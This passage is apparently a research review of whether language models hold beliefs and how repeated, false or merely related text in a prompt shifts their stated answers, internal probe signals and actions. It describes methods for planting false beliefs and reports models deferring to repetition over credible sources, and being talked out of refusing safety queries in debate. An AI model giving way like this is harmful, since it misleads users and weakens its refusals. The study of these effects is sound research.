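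This is good evidence that belief is a useful description of what capable models do with information in a prompt. It is weaker evidence about facts stored in the weights, since each prompt contained the patient's details or the transcript of the game. An exposure study could use the same method by asking many questions that depend on the puck, before and after the false texts, and checking whether one shift in *z* explains all the changes in the answers. If only the answer to the direct question changed, one shift in *z* would not explain the results.

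### Four criteria for an internal signal

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour is enough to establish what a model believes. The usual way to find out what people believe is to offer them bets, but a model can't receive winnings, and they may not motivate it. Researchers have complete access to a model's activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for a representation there. They set out four criteria for treating it as belief-like, each of which can be met to a degree.

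| Criterion | What it requires | How a signal could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | It does no better than chance on simple facts |
| Coherence | It gives consistent results across paraphrases, negations and combinations of statements | It marks a statement and its negation as true |
| Uniformity | One decoding method works across subjects | The truth direction for cities is reversed for animals |
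| Use | The model relies on it, in the way it would rely on a belief, to produce its output | Changing it makes no difference to what the model does |

A probe can be accurate without being coherent. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. Suppose a probe gives "hockey players hit a puck" a score of 0.93 and "hockey players do not hit a puck" a score of 0.88. The first score alone would suggest that the probe detects a belief, but the two together make it more likely that it detects something about the topic or the wording.

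Researchers can test a signal for coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. However, a coherent signal can track something other than truth. A signal for "most Westerners believe this" would behave much like one for "this is true" when a statement is negated, and the two would agree on nearly every settled fact that researchers could use as a test.

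A signal may be accurate, coherent and uniform without influencing the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in capable models, probes trained on simple statements generalized to logical transformations, question answering and statements whose truth depended on a passage. These results address much of the first three criteria, but the experiments did not test whether the models used the directions the probes identified. We can't assume they did, because in Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments, directions that classified about equally well differed widely in their effect on the answers.

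Testing for use is difficult because a belief doesn't dictate any particular output. An honest model and one trying to mislead someone about hockey would both benefit from knowing that players use a puck, but they would say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a test in which a model advises someone going out in the rain who could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. It is better evidence than a change in the model's answer from "TRUE" to "FALSE", because the model has acted on the claim without being asked about it.

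Requiring accuracy is awkward for exposure experiments, which try to give a model false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. They point out that whoever controls the training data could trick a model into terrible beliefs, much as Descartes' demon might trick a person. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models perform well, but they acknowledge that reasonableness might suit models trained on specially written data, as in most exposure studies. Researchers can't learn anything from a signal that is wrong about everything, so it makes sense to require accuracy on ordinary facts that the false texts don't touch. If a signal passes that test, a wrong value on a claim from those texts can count as a false belief.

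### Testing the criteria on probes and attention heads

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) apply all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the residual stream (the activations that pass from layer to layer) and on the outputs of single attention heads.

Accuracy was strong in large models. Steering along the probe directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. They also count uniformity as met, because training the probes on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can hold attitudes towards propositions under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, an undemanding version of the view that a state is a belief if it functions as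 one.

Their results on use and accuracy support that conclusion better than their results on coherence and uniformity do. A probe trained on many subjects may find a direction that works for all of them even if the model handles each somewhat differently, so testing the probe on a subject absent from its training data is a harder test of uniformity. For coherence, they used calibrated probes and checked whether probes trained on one data set worked on another. The second check is close to a test of uniformity, unless the data sets differ in logical form. Neither replaces a direct test of whether the signal reverses when a sentence is negated.

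Deciding whether a moderately coherent model has beliefs requires a judgment about how much inconsistency to allow. Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold, and people are inconsistent too. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes on 12 models to estimate probabilities for single statements and for conditionals of the form "Given *x*, *P*". They then checked the estimates against a version of the probability rules that allows for statements that are neither true nor false. At most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied the rules exactly, but the typical correction needed was small, from 1.5 percentage points per probability for statements about cities to 6.2 for word definitions.

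Given figures like these, requiring perfect coherence would rule out belief in every model, and probably in every person. A better standard for exposure research is to compare a claim's signal with the model's signals for ordinary facts. If the signal for "hockey players hit a ball" is about as consistent across negations and paraphrases as those are, its remaining inconsistency is no special reason to deny that the model believes the claim. If it is much less consistent, the model has probably learned the wording without forming the belief.

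### Should a belief also be stable?

Herrmann and Levinstein apply their criteria at a single moment and leave open the question of change over time. They hesitate to require stability while training is changing the weights, but think it may be reasonable to expect some of a model's beliefs to persist as new information arrives within one conversation.

Dies and colleagues quantify that idea. They take a statement *P* that a probe classifies as believed and pair it with every other statement *x* in the data set that the probe does not classify as disbelieved. The stability of *P* is the share of these pairs for which the estimated probability of *P* given *x* stays above a threshold. Typical stability was 0.88 for statements about the locations of cities and 0.71 for statements about medical uses of drugs. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe assigned to any believed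 statement. Because the probe has three classes (true, false and neither), this threshold can be as low as a third, so a belief can pass with quite weak support.

The strength of a model's support for a statement explained, by itself, less than half of the variation in stability. To test whether the remaining variation affected behaviour, Dies and colleagues matched pairs of statements with similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model about each, and then disagreed with its answer three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability of the original answer swung more on average for the less stable statement. But the typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero in 24 of the 36. The measure also counts increases in that probability as swings. Stability in the activations may predict resistance to pressure,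 but the link looks weak so far.

*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models stay consistent with their earlier answers as a conversation develops. It uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so any choice commits the model to a position and none is a mistake. Further training on code and mathematics made models more consistent with these choices, although it also led to more logical failures. Increasing model size alone did not improve consistency.

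Smolin and Wilder found another kind of instability when they had two models reason about a case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Part of what looks like a model's belief therefore exists only within one conversation, and in-context exposure can change only that part.

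Stability should not be a condition for belief in general. If a belief had to resist change, no exposure experiment could show that a model had lost one, because losing it would mean the model had never believed it. Dies and colleagues also point out that a wrong judgment that resists all counterevidence would be highly stable but unreliable. The cause of the change is more informative. A newly acquired belief about hockey should survive a paraphrase, a change of topic and a user who merely says "are you sure?", but it should weaken when someone quotes the official rules. A model that yields as easily to these superficial changes as to the rules has a fragile preference, while a model that yields to neither may have a belief but does not hold it because of evidence.

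### The case against talking about belief

Wilder notes in *Do LLMs Have Beliefs* that some critics think the whole discussion is a category error. A language model assigns probabilities to strings. When it gives "ball" a probability of 0.45, this reflects how likely the word is to come next in a text of this kind. A good predictor of text will therefore give high probabilities to falsehoods whenever the text is likely to contain them, such as the claim that the earth is flat on a flat-earth forum. A person who asserts something takes a position and can be held to it, whereas the model has only predicted words. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's version of the objection, that all a bare language model does "at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

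Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they came to track the truth in some areas because it helped them do that. A model might likewise predict text better by keeping track of which statements are true. For a functionalist, an internal signal that tracks truth and guides the output in the right way is a belief, whatever the model was trained to do.

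The reply refutes the claim that a language model couldn't have beliefs, but it doesn't show that the log-likelihood difference counts as one, because a probability over answers is exactly what the critics are describing. Evidence about how a model uses an answer could separate the two views in practice, since merely predicting the word "ball" is unlikely to lead a model to recommend different equipment. Even then, Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. That disagreement is about the meaning of "belief", and no exposure experiment could settle it. The criteria can still distinguish between cases. When the hockey model first answered "ball", its preference had changed, but its answers were not yet consistent enough with one another to call the change a new belief.

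## Repeated text in the prompt and what models then say

The simplest experiments change only the prompt and measure only what the model says it believes. They can't show that a model has acquired a lasting belief, but they require little compute, so researchers can run them on many claims and models.

### GPT-3 and the illusory truth effect

In early 2023, Griffin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 shows the illusory truth effect. They wrote 100 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome" and "Death Metal is very popular in Finland", and simulated 1,000 participants. For each participant, a first prompt asked GPT-3 to rate 32 statements on six-point scales, eight each for truth, interest, importance and sentiment (from sad to cheerful). A second prompt listed those ratings and asked for 32 more, half of them for new statements and half for statements from the first prompt,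 usually on a different scale.

The researchers then fitted a line to the average ratings:

*r*′ = *r* + offset + tilt × (*r* − 3.5)

Here *r* is a statement's average rating without earlier exposure, *r*′ is its average rating after exposure, and 3.5 is the middle of the scale. The offset is how much the average rating rises for a statement that starts at 3.5. A negative tilt means that ratings rise more for statements that start with low ratings.

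GPT-3's truth ratings had an offset of 0.54 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.95) and a tilt of −0.18, so a statement first rated 2 would rise by 0.81 and one first rated 5 by 0.27. The offset was about twice the human figure of 0.26 for the same statements. The offsets for interest (−0.20), sentiment (0.03) and importance (0.00) did not reliably differ from zero, so only truth ratings showed a general rise, as in people.

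When GPT-3 had also rated a statement's truth in the first prompt, the offset for truth was 0.00. People showed no reliable rise in this condition either, and Griffin and colleagues count this as another match. But the second prompt included GPT-3's earlier rating, in a line of the form "Earlier you rated the interest of...", so GPT-3 could repeat the number when the scale was the same both times. The result may therefore have nothing to do with why people resist the effect after judging truth the first time.

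Some of GPT-3's truth ratings were also inaccurate to begin with. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the maximum rating of 6.0, while people gave it 2.0. The effect of exposure also varied more from statement to statement in GPT-3 than in people.

Griffin and colleagues offer four explanations for the rise. The ratings fit all four, and more than one could be right. First, the model's internal activity may differ for statements that have already appeared, and this difference may make the label "true" more likely, much as fluency does in people. Second, if a word's meaning is the way people use it, part of the meaning of "true" may be that it suits statements people have heard before. Third, the training text may record people coming to accept what they hear often, and the model may reproduce that pattern. In that case, GPT-3 was predicting how a person influenced by repetition would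 rate the statement, which doesn't require it to believe the statement. Fourth, the model may have learned a pattern that was never in the text.

### Five showings in a news feed

OpenAI has since deprecated that version of GPT-3. In September 2026, Bouleimen and colleagues reused the 100 statements in their simulated social media feeds, where one statement appeared five times before the model rated it. They tested four small models: Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. They ran the first three at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens) and GPT-5-nano at one. These seven combinations produced 336,000 ratings.

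That number overstates the amount of evidence. The three repeats of each run gave nearly identical ratings, even at the higher temperature, and changing the temperature made no significant difference. The independent evidence is closer to 100 statements, each tested in ten different sets of feeds.

The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

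| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They classify Qwen's rise as mere exposure, since all four ratings went up and importance went up most. GPT-5-nano showed neither effect. Its small differences in truth and importance ratings were not statistically significant, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, which they describe as a small illusory truth effect combined with a reversed exposure effect.

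The contrast between Gemma and Qwen is less certain than these labels suggest. Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment also rose by more than half a point, so much of the rise in its truth ratings could be part of a general rise in ratings. The researchers also fitted the same kind of line as in the GPT-3 study, whose offset estimates the rise for a statement in the middle of the scale. Gemma's offset was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance at the higher temperature, and 0.92 and 0.82 at the lower one. By this measure, its truth ratings did not clearly rise more than its importance ratings. The two measures can disagree because low-rated statements gain more from repetition, so the average rise depends partly on the initial ratings.

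Llama came closest to the GPT-3 pattern, in which only truth ratings rise, but its effect was a tenth of a point. Gemma's and Qwen's ratings rose by about a full point, far more than people's did after a single showing. So no model matched people in both the size and the pattern of the effect.

The other posts in the feeds strongly affected the ratings. Differences between sets of feeds accounted for 25.3% of the variation in ratings, and differences between statements accounted for 24.3%. The model, the type of rating and repetition together accounted for only 6.4%. A study that used a single set of filler posts could therefore mistake their influence for an effect of repetition.

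The task may also have raised the ratings. The prompt told the model that it was a Twitter user and had to reshare or comment on at least one post in each feed. In the sample conversation that Bouleimen and colleagues publish, the model twice reshared the repeated statement, that a small number of women have an extra form of colour vision, and then rated it "possibly true". A character who has just reshared a claim might be expected to think it has some truth. GPT-5-nano sometimes kept reacting as a social media user when it should have been giving ratings, so the role could continue after the feeds ended. Comparing the ratings of statements a model reshared with those of statements it ignored would show how much of the rise depends on its own earlier actions.

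### Repetition against knowledge and against better sources

Many of the statements in those two studies are obscure, so the models may have had little knowledge that conflicted with them. Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, added false information to factual questions, including questions that a model had answered correctly without it. When the false information led to a wrong answer, the model's uncertainty rose by up to 56.6%. But repeating the same falsehood could lower uncertainty to as much as 52.8% below its level on the original prompts. The effect of repetition also differed between models. In one example, it made GPT-3.5 less certain, while models from the Mistral and LLaMA families switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

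After the same wrong answer has appeared several times, a model can predict it with low uncertainty by copying, without believing it. This pattern therefore does not necessarily show doubt followed by conviction. A better test would be to ask a question whose answer depends on the false information but uses different words.

When pieces of information in a prompt conflict, models tend to prefer the one from a more credible source, but *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Most models even preferred repeated information with no named source to information with a named source, and repetition had an even stronger effect when neither piece of information had a named source. Instructions to pay attention to credibility and repetition weakened the bias, but not enough to restore the original preferences.

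Two unattributed reports might come from different witnesses, but a source that repeats itself adds no evidence. The models' preference therefore looks more like a response to how much text is on each side than a judgment about evidence.

### Passages that don't mention the claim

In all of these experiments, the prompt contained the information that the model then judged or used. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) left that information out in *Reading Too Much into Context*. They took nine false claims about wind energy, such as the claim that turbine gearbox oil has to be changed every 500 hours, and paired each with a true statement on a related point. For each pair, they had GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, write eight passages about everyday activities outside wind energy. One passage describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent complete changes of lubricating fluid, without mentioning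 turbines or 500 hours.

The researchers gave the model one passage, with no instruction to use it, and then asked whether to accept or reject a statement. They compared the probabilities of the two answers, averaging over six prompt formats and both orders of the options. Because the model saw the passage only once, the experiment tests the influence of surrounding text, not of repetition.

| Model and statements | Acceptance without a passage | Acceptance with a passage | Change in percentage points |
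| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 E4B, false | 17.4% | 25.9% | +8.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B, false | 13.6% | 36.4% | +22.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, false | 8.5% | 18.9% | +10.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, false | 11.9% | 26.5% | +14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, false | 17.3% | 33.3% | +16.0 |
| Average of the five, false | 13.7% | 28.2% | +14.5 |
| Average of the five, true | 88.6% | 88.8% | +0.2 |

This is a strong test because it removes several ordinary reasons for a model to change its answer. If a passage said that turbine oil lasts 500 hours, a model could copy the claim or defer to the writer, and it might be right to, since a report is normally some evidence for what it reports. A passage about a sawmill contains no claims or facts about turbines, so the model has nothing to copy or defer to, and a careful reader's answer should hardly change.

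"Hardly" is necessary because the sawmill passage has the same pattern as the false claim. Someone who knew nothing about turbines might reasonably take one heavily used gearbox as a weak guide to another. The passage also mentions frequent oil changes, which could make the claim seem more plausible by association. Zheng and colleagues compared these passages only with no passage at all. It would help to add a passage on an unrelated subject, which should have no effect if the effect comes from the parallel, and one about a sawmill gearbox that ran for years on the same oil, which should make the model less likely to accept the claim.

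The true statements serve as a check on whether the passages simply made "accept" more likely. The check is imperfect because acceptance started at 88.6% and had little room to rise, so comparing odds is fairer. For the false claims, the average odds of acceptance rose by a factor of about 2.5. The same factor would raise acceptance of the true statements to about 95%, a gain of roughly 6 points. The actual gain was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 5.5. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the passages did affect false claims more, but by a smaller margin than the raw difference of 14 points implies.

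Another of their experiments shows that mentioning a product can affect a model's choice more than whether the mention is praise or criticism. Models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and the specifications in the prompt left only one right answer. The researchers added customer reviews of irrelevant features, such as packaging. Praise for the wrong product raised its probability by 19.2 points, and criticism raised it by 17.1. If the models had taken in the criticism and acted on it, the product's probability should not have risen, so most of the effect seems to have come from drawing attention to the product.

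Surrounding text also influenced larger models, at least when there was no correct answer. In one task, an arts centre has a new way of folding greeting cards and can either try it on ten sets or use it on all eighty. Across 24 such tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option 50.5% of the time with no passage and 0.5% of the time after reading about procedures that had gone wrong in other organisations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 chose that option about 40 percentage points more or less often, depending on which choice the passage supported. Zheng and colleagues did not test these models on the wind-energy claims.

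Favourable reports moved Qwen3-32B's choices by 55 points when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, compared with 31 points when it did not. It was the only model tested with written reasoning. In 25 of the 48 pieces of reasoning that the researchers examined, the model noted a limit to what the passage could show and then relied on the passage anyway.

### Long reading and long discussion

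In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied much longer prompts. They asked a model a question, had it read, do research or talk with another model, and then asked the question again with the accumulated text still in the prompt. They measured stated belief by having the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement, and the shift is the percentage of cases in which its choice changed. They also measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, counting movement away from the model's original side as positive. A move from 70 to 45 scores +25, and a move from 70 to 80 scores −10.

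In the best-known result, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of debate with another model. The debates moved its position by an average of 29 points on the agreement scale. The other model argued for the opposite position, so GPT-5 was responding to persuasion as well as exposure. The questions were moral dilemmas and safety queries, and the researchers picked safety queries that one model accepted and the other refused. A change on one of these queries may mean that one model talked the other into helping, which is closer to compliance than to a new belief about the world.

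Six models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. xAI's Grok-4 changed the most answers, 27.2%, while the other five models changed between 6.7% and 18.4%. When the models did their own web research instead, none changed more than 10.8%. The reports from that research mostly contained short excerpts and summaries, which may be why they had less influence.

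The models' stated beliefs moved towards the politics of the text they read, so the changes can't all be random. But the percentages count every change, including any that would have happened if the researchers had only asked the same questions twice. Asking the same questions after a long neutral text would give a baseline rate of change to subtract from these percentages. The questions in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, where every option is correct, would suit this comparison.

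Geng and colleagues also tested which part of the reading caused the change by replacing up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic with a marker. With 200 sentences removed from conservative texts, Grok-4 still changed its answer in 90% of cases, the same as with the full text. The rate is much higher than 27.2% because this test used a small selection of texts and topics. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate after conservative texts fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, but with three texts and ten topics, this was a drop from five cases to two. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information on a topic. If so, a model may be inferring what kind of person wrote the text and answering as that person would, without being persuaded by any argument.

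The models' behaviour only partly followed their stated beliefs. To measure behaviour, the researchers gave each model a task in which its choice of action implied a position, which GPT-5-mini then identified. After debate, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs and 40.6% of its actions, while Claude-4-Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated beliefs and 40.0% of its actions. After reading, Grok-4 changed 27.2% of its stated beliefs and 23.3% of its actions, while Gemini-2.5-Pro changed 13.0% and 25.6%. The results section calls beliefs and behaviour partially misaligned, which fits these numbers better than the abstract's description of them as aligned.

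If a single belief determined both what a model says and what it does, the two should change together on each question. Even similar overall rates of change would not show this, because a model could change its stated view on gun control and its actions on plastic bags. The timing also differed when one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds. Most of the change in stated belief came early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew.

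### Separating belief from priming and compliance

A model's truth rating for a claim can rise after exposure for at least three reasons. In priming, the text makes some words, topics or answers more likely without affecting what the model takes to be true. In compliance, the model gives the answer the prompt seems to call for, for example by staying in character or agreeing with an insistent conversation partner. In belief change, the model takes the claim to be true and relies on it. A higher rating given in the same prompt as the text could result from any of the three.

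The existing controls rule out some other explanations but don't establish that the model believes the claim. Ratings of interest and importance can detect a general preference for familiar statements, but not priming specific to truth, which could arise if models have learned from their training text that people call repeated statements true. Removing the claim from the passage prevents the model from copying it, but the remaining text can still influence the answer by association. Measuring actions comes closest to testing belief, but an action in the same conversation may just be consistent with what the model has already said.

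The most useful addition would be to repeat a denial of the claim in some prompts, then ask a practical question that doesn't state the claim. For example, one of the 100 statements used with GPT-3 is "Orchids grow wild in every continent", which is false because none grow in Antarctica. One group of prompts could repeat this sentence five times, and another could repeat "It is not true that orchids grow wild in every continent" five times. The model would then be asked to help someone choose field guides for a trip to Antarctica from a list of three, covering lichens, mosses and orchids.

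| Explanation | After five assertions | After five denials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priming | It recommends the orchid guide more often | It recommends the orchid guide more often |
| Compliance | It agrees with the claim if asked, but its recommendation stays the same | It rejects the claim if asked, but its recommendation stays the same |
| Belief | It recommends the orchid guide more often | It recommends the orchid guide no more often than before, or less |

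The denials separate priming from belief because they contain almost the same words as the assertions. The product reviews suggest that this test would be hard to pass, since criticism promoted a product almost as much as praise did. People pass a similar test, because a cue that a statement is false slightly reverses the illusory truth effect. The practical question helps to separate compliance from belief because it contains no claim to agree with and doesn't hint at the answer someone wants.

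Role-play could still produce the pattern expected from belief. A model acting as a gullible Twitter user might recommend the orchid guide because that user would. The researchers would therefore need to ask the question both within the role and after telling the model to drop it. The recommendation would count in favour of belief only if the model still gave it after being told to drop the role.

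## Repeated text in the prompt and what changes inside

Rating experiments don't show whether enough copies of a claim would overturn any answer. Hu and colleagues proved that when a prompt repeats one assertion *N* times between a question and a cue to answer, the activation that determines the model's answer approaches a fixed value as *N* grows.

### Why the effect of identical copies levels off

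The proof starts with a single attention head. The head gives each earlier token a score *s* and outputs a weighted average of the information *v* that those tokens carry:

output = (sum of *e*^*s* × *v*) / (sum of *e*^*s*)

In an invented example, *v* is one number, positive if it favours "ball" and negative if it favours "puck". The question has a weight of 8 and a value of −3. Each copy of "hockey players hit a ball" has a weight of 1 and a value of +1. The output is the weighted average of these values, which after *N* copies is (*N* − 24)/(*N* + 8). It rises from −3 with no copies to 0 after 24, +0.70 after 100 and +0.97 after 1,000. It never reaches +1, because the average always includes the question's value of −3.

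Real copies differ only in their distance from the end of the prompt. The models in the study use rotary position embedding, which makes a token's score rise and fall in waves as its distance grows. Over enough copies the waves average out, so the head's output still settles. The layer then combines its heads' outputs and does its calculation on the single token. Both steps are continuous, so their output settles when their input does.

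The second layer is harder to analyze because the first layer has added information from the preceding text to each copy, so the copies no longer have identical activations. But copy 901 has almost the same text before it as copy 900. Hu and colleagues proved that the activations of late copies become arbitrarily similar, which let them repeat the averaging argument at every layer.

The theorem assumes an infinite context window and activations that stay within fixed bounds. Those bounds alone prevent the preference for "ball" from growing without limit. The theorem adds that the preference eventually settles instead of fluctuating forever, but it doesn't guarantee that this happens soon. For example, a wave that advances by a thousandth of a radian per copy completes less than a sixth of a cycle after 1,000 copies.

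### Why some answers flip and others don't

Hu and colleagues measure the preference by subtracting the unembedding matrix's row for the model's original answer from its row for the asserted false answer, then taking the dot product of the result and the final activation. This gives the difference between the two logits, as in the logit lens but with the false answer first, so it is positive when the false answer has the higher logit.

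Because the activation settles, the gap does too, and its final sign determines the answer. If the rest of the model in the example adds a constant −0.5, the gap approaches +0.5 and "ball" takes the lead at the 57th copy. If it adds −2, the gap approaches −1 and "ball" never takes the lead, however many copies there are. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues saw some answers flip almost at once, some flip only after many copies and some never change.

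They conclude that repeated assertions do not act as accumulating evidence. If each copy were an independent witness who was twice as likely to say "ball" when it was true as when it was false, each copy would double the odds, and 20 copies would multiply them by about a million. A careful reader would ignore every copy after the first, but the response of the model in the example keeps changing over dozens of copies. The levelling off results from averaging, so it doesn't show that the model has recognised the copies as redundant.

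The proof also has a consequence that is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the limit as dependent on the question. As *N* grows, the share of attention that goes to anything outside the copies, including the question, falls to zero at every layer. The question also stops influencing the late copies, so in the strict limit the final activation depends only on the repeated sentence and the last token of the cue. For "puck" to survive in that limit, the model would have to favour it after reading almost nothing but "hockey players hit a ball".

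Real prompts may be far from that limit. If one token of the question scores 10 points higher than the tokens in the copies, it gets about 22,000 times the weight of each of them. Against 1,000 copies of a ten-token sentence, it would get more than two-thirds of that head's attention. Some of models' resistance at 1,000 copies may exist only because the question still receives much of the attention.

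### Tests at 1,000 copies

Hu and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on three sets of questions. They counted a layer as settled if the variation left at the end of the run was small compared with the total shift. The table gives the percentage of layers, rounded to the nearest whole number, that had settled at *N* = 1,000 with a tolerance of 1%. The first number in each cell is for attention and the second is for the calculation on the single token.

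| Model | OpenBookQA | Mintaka | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon3-7B | 82 / 81 | 79 / 81 | 85 / 86 |
| Mistral-7B | 79 / 91 | 66 / 69 | 73 / 73 |
| Apollo-1-4B | 80 / 79 | 87 / 91 | 93 / 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84 / 84 | 87 / 90 | 93 / 94 |
| Falcon3-3B | 87 / 88 | 93 / 94 | 95 / 94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 / 34 | 74 / 69 | 76 / 69 |

Most layers had settled in most cases. The clear exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B on OpenBookQA, where fewer than half had settled. With a tolerance of 10%, its figures rise to 93% and 87%, so its layers were close to settling but still changing. These percentages don't show which layers were unsettled, and a few near the top could affect the answer more than many near the bottom.

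The researchers also estimated the limiting gap from a single long run and used its sign to predict whether repetition would change the answer. At 1,000 copies, their predictions of whether a correct answer would become incorrect were right 80.0% of the time on average, and their predictions of whether an incorrect answer would become correct were right 82.2% of the time.

These figures support the theory less than they seem to. The researchers calculated the estimate using each layer's actual input from a run with *N* copies, then compared it with the model's answer at the same *N*. The comparison is closer to a test of the approximation than to a prediction of what more copies would do.

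The correct predictions were also nearly all predictions of change. Hu and colleagues report accuracy and F1, a score that reflects both missed changes and false alarms. If F1 treats a change as the outcome to detect, the two numbers together imply how often the method correctly predicted no change. For five of the six models, this was at most about 6% of cases at 1,000 copies. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B had many correct predictions of no change, including in about half of the cases that started from a correct answer. So the evidence that the method can identify answers that repetition won't change comes largely from the model whose layers had settled least.

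None of this carries over to varied documents. The averaging argument works because every copy contributes the same information to the average. Ten news reports with different wording and details would each contribute something new, and the proof doesn't show that their effect would level off in the same way. Hu and colleagues distinguish their setting from work on prompts with many independent examples, where a model's predictions can behave like Bayesian inference from growing evidence. The proof also assumes fixed weights, so it doesn't apply to exposure during training.

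### Scoring a belief while the model reasons

Hu and colleagues measured the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) followed two rival answers while a model reasoned in writing. They were testing for one proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires a system to form beliefs, act on them and monitor them. They define a belief, which need not be true, as a representation that emerges in the activations in response to an input and guides what the model writes next.

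Their measure, belief dominance, uses a form of activation patching. They take an activation from the model's reasoning and use it to replace the activation for "x" in a separate run on the words "Sure, I'll tell you about x". The model then continues the sentence. If the activation came from reasoning about the capital of France, the continuation might describe Paris. They insert the activation at several layers in turn, and the activation scores 1 for Paris if any of the continuations names Paris, and 0 otherwise.

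The belief dominance of Paris is the average of these scores over the reasoning, using a band of the model's middle and upper layers. With invented numbers, if 12 of 20 activations produce "Paris" and 5 produce "New York", the difference in belief dominance is 0.60 − 0.25 = +0.35. A positive difference means the true answer is dominant.

The researchers tested Gemma-3 27B and Llama-3.3 70B on 300 factual questions each, using only questions the model answered correctly without interference. The table gives the median difference for each kind of text they added.

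| Added text | Gemma | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +0.45 | +0.61 |
| A warning that the model's memory for facts is unreliable | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| The false answer, mentioned in a neutral sentence | +0.34 | +0.49 |
| The false answer, asserted and credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | +0.27 |
| The false answer, asserted with no source | −0.35 | +0.21 |
| The false answer, asserted and credited to Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | +0.20 |
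| The false answer, asserted, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | +0.26 |
| The false answer, asserted, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | +0.12 |

Source reliability moved the score in the expected direction, but much less than the assertion itself did. An anonymous Reddit post moved Gemma's score by 0.67, and crediting the claim to an encyclopedia instead moved it only 0.18 further. A claim with no source had almost the same effect on both models' scores as one from the encyclopedia. Casting doubt on the model's memory moved the score by only 0.03 for Gemma and 0.05 for Llama, though the prompt offered no rival answer.

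The neutral mention, a sentence such as "Ankara is a city" before a question about the capital of Afghanistan, controls for priming. It lowered the score by 0.11 to 0.12. A bare assertion lowered it by a further 0.69 in Gemma and 0.28 in Llama, so the presence of the word can't explain most of the change.

The internal change may still reflect what the model is writing about rather than what it takes to be true. A model that has just read a false statement is likely to discuss it, perhaps by writing that the user says the capital is New York. Activations from that passage will tend to produce "New York" even if the model is about to reject the claim. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over the whole reasoning to reduce the influence of passing mentions, but this helps less if the model spends a paragraph refuting the claim. They leave comparing the score with the written reasoning to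 future work. A simple first test would be to count how often each answer appears in the reasoning and check whether the score predicts the final answer better than that count, as a belief signal should.

The score correlates with the final answer. The difference was typically positive when the models gave the true answer and negative when they gave the false one. However, the score covers everything up to the words "Final answer:", and the reasoning may already have stated a conclusion by then. It would be more informative if the score from the first few sentences predicted the answer.

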